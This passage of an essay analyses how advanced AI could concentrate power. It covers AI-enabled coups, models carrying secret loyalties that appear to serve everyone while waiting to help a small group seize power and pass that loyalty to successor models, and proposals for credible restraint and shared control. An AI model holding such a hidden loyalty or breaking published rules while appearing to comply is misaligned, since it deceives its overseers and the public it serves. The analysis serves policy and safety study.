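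AI could end that dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company's executives could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would seem to serve everyone until it had a chance to help them take power. Because AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty could pass to later models. A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and use them for hacking, strategy and weapons design on a scale nobody else could match. The plotters would not have to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way.

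A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 90% chance.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, and most versions require machines that can do the work of soldiers, police and office staff. But a power that wanted to disarm everyone would have to build much of this machinery anyway. To stop an attack within minutes, it would need monitors almost everywhere and forces that respond at once. Anyone who gained control of that system could use it to rule. If the dominant power were an AI system, it might need no human accomplices.

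### When there is no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why totalitarian governments had not lasted longer. One reason is that leaders die, and their successors may be less committed. Stalin's and Mao's successors both relaxed the systems they inherited. Another is that richer and freer countries showed subjects and officials that they could live better. Caplan feared that new technology would help leaders live longer and identify disloyal colleagues, and that a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand.

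That number is only a guess, and Caplan made it long before today's AI. An AI system could solve the succession problem more directly than anything he considered. A ruler could train it to enforce his principles after his death. Its copies would not grow old or lose faith, though a later owner might retrain them.

Bostrom similarly warns that a world order under one government would have a single point of failure. With many states, a bad ideology may ruin one country while others learn to avoid it. If such an ideology took over a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

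Leaving destructive power dispersed could still be worse than concentrating it. Bostrom argues that someone who values living in a sovereign state might reasonably accept a world government if the alternative were as bad as a nuclear holocaust. A 1% yearly risk of devastation becomes a 63% risk over a century. If a monopoly on force removed that risk but had a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, dispersal would be better only if the tyranny were more than about three times as bad as the devastation. The tyranny might well be that much worse, because a civilization that loses 15% of its people can recover.

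Dispersed weapons also protect liberty less well than people may assume. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect the Kim government from foreigners but do nothing for the people it rules. A citizen with a pathogen could kill a great many of a tyrant's subjects but could not use it to overthrow the tyrant. Rulers have had more to fear from soldiers who might disobey, independent courts, and neighbouring states that sheltered their opponents. In principle, a dominant power could take away the pathogens and leave these restraints in place, but it would have to accept limits on the system it built for disarmament.

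### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A dispute in the United States has tested whether a company can impose such limits on a government. In late 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote current laws.

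On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

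The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, quoted by the local news site WFMD, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore partly about who should decide which uses to allow. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

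The democratic case for Thayer's position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But a promise to use AI only lawfully is no stronger than the government's reading of the law, which may be secret. The NSA collected Americans' phone records for years under an interpretation the public had never seen.

The courts have disagreed so far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems, and was arguing mainly that it could not trust the company.

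On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a separate case over an order under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that using Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged in late November that the full court would probably grant the rehearing.

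Anthropic's restrictions were weaker than the fight over them might suggest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they existed only in contracts. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The department also had other suppliers, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it was about to finish replacing Claude in classified work, well before the courts had finished. One willing seller can defeat a supplier's refusal, just as it can defeat a control on materials.

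The surveillance restriction also protected only Americans. The military's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The restriction would have done little to stop a government from monitoring the other 96% of humanity.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Anthropic could at least sue the government, but a foreign country that has disarmed depends much more on the dominant power's word, and the fates of Libya and Ukraine give it reason to doubt such assurances. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning use overwhelming AI-based power to threaten their survival.

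They identify two main problems. One is the commitment problem, which is worse here because penalties that seem large today may be trivial to a far stronger United States. The other is that the people in charge may change, or may become more aggressive as domination becomes feasible.

A condition from their model shows how much the second problem matters. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, V what another state would lose if that happened, and c what it would lose by fighting a preventive war now. The other state holds back only if

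p × V ≤ c

If V is 100 and c is 20, the other state can tolerate a risk of up to 20%. Suppose the American advantage would last through three elections, each with an independent 10% chance of producing an aggressive government. The chance that at least one does is 27%, so the other state would attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

A government can try to prove its good intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

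| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Public vows that would embarrass it later |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems obey their rules |
| Installment cost | In the future, whatever it does | Continued yearly funding for that work |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

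A government can prove little about its restraint by taking on sunk or installment costs. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 20 units worse off, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 from overriding others' interests. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 units to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and then gain the 100. It can therefore copy any such signal that a restrained government would be willing to send.

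A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because one of at least 100 would keep even an aggressive government to its word. But if AI raised the gain from trampling to 1,000, a penalty of 100 would no longer be enough. Damage to the government's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to.

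Other governments are easier to reassure when they are uncertain about the future. Suppose they could tolerate a 20% risk of being trampled by the United States. They see a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then trample them. The combined risk is 12.5%, which is below their limit. Restraint then has to keep the risk from rising, which Patell and Guest think is much more feasible than reassuring a state that is sure it will become a victim.

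The ability to make binding promises is also a drawback when others make threats. Patell and Guest warn that adversaries might coerce the United States into commitments it should not make. A threatener could demand a permanent limit on American AI instead of money, and might prefer the limit because it would also protect him from later punishment.

### Building restraint into machines

Patell and Guest's more ambitious idea is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes trampling very difficult or impossible instead of merely less attractive. For example, the United States could build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to even when their operators ask.

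Developers could pursue this by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Even a rule that officials could easily remove would send some signal, especially if they had to remove it in public. But to make it a guarantee, developers would have to train AI systems to follow their specifications reliably, which nobody knows how to do. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply train it to stop refusing requests, so other governments would have to check that nobody had altered the approved models and that no secret ones existed.

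A model that followed the rule might still help invent something that others could use to break it, or help build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider making each model refuse to work on such a successor. But people might then be unable to correct a mistake in the rule, and a tyrant could use the same method to make his own principles permanent.

A sovereignty rule would also conflict with preventive disarmament, since bombing another country's laboratory violates its sovereignty. The dominant power could add an exception for dangerous states, but if it decided which states were dangerous, the rule would reassure few other states.

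Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable as a deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it abused its power, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a much richer future United States. The host would also have to act before American forces took the chips back, so an aggressor would need to attack the victim and the host at the same time.

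"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To trust them, other states would have to know that the United States had few ordinary weapons left and that nobody could trigger the shields by faking an attack. Making a weapon switch off outside a permitted area is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. A state armed solely with active shields could not use preventive strikes to disarm others.

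A penalty could also take effect automatically. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted otherwise. European governments used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. But the procedure applied only to Iran, so the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018.

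Most of these assurances would fail under a complete monopoly, in which nobody could hurt the dominant power or deny it anything it needed. Its leaders might still care about their reputation, but other states could not punish them for losing it. The leaders could also retake a deposit or do without it. Built-in limits would last longest, because they do not rely on anyone to punish a violation. Even so, the dominant power could build new systems without them, and inspectors who discovered this would have nobody to call on for help. It therefore has to accept binding limits before the others disarm.

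### Who could enforce the rules

The same difficulty affects institutions that might restrain a disarming or monitoring body, such as a system of divided keys. Suppose nine governments each hold a key to a surveillance archive, any five can open it together, and each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to misuse it. The chance that at least five are willing is about 0.09%, compared with 10% if one government held the only key. Requiring all nine keys would prevent more misuse, but a threatener could then block the system by intimidating a single government.

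Those odds assume that each government can safely refuse. From 1959 to 1963, firing an American Thor missile based in Britain required both a British and an American key. Britain's veto was effective because the missiles stood on its territory and its own airmen operated them. A dominant power that had disarmed the other eight governments could threaten them until they gave up their keys, or build a second archive without locks. Patell and Guest note that the locks on nuclear weapons are similarly limited, since they stop an individual from firing without authorization but not the military as a whole.

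Shared control by a coalition works as long as its members can withhold something the coalition needs, such as troops, money or data. A member without forces or advanced AI of its own may have only a vote. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the most powerful AI capabilities so that no small group can use them alone. This would preserve a check on power, but it would also give thieves more places to steal those capabilities from.

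Published rules help outsiders notice abuse, though a model with a secret loyalty could break them while appearing to comply. Someone also has to act on the abuse, and in a democracy voters, journalists and employees can do that. But employees have less influence once AI systems do their work, and foreigners cannot vote the government out.

Courts depend on officials to obey their rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Domestic courts have more influence over their own government, but they can only apply existing law. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them, and presidents have argued that some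 air campaigns do not count as hostilities. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and take much less than a week.

Expiry dates have the advantage that a power ends if nobody acts. The law behind the NSA's phone-records programme lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not renew it. Expiry also makes sense because, as Bostrom points out, a vulnerability can close, for instance when better defences make a weapon much less harmful. But the body running the surveillance would know most about whether the danger had passed, and would have the most to lose by admitting it. Monitoring devices that stopped working unless several countries renewed a code each year would make the surveillance harder to extend,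 provided that the dominant power could not make its own.

Each of these checks depends on someone outside the dominant power still being able to withhold something it needs. Other countries could have this leverage without weapons if they supplied its chips, hosted its data centres, or employed the engineers who keep its monitors running. A power with a large lead in AI would have good reason to bring all of this work home. If it did, the countries it had disarmed would lose their last means of holding it to its promises.
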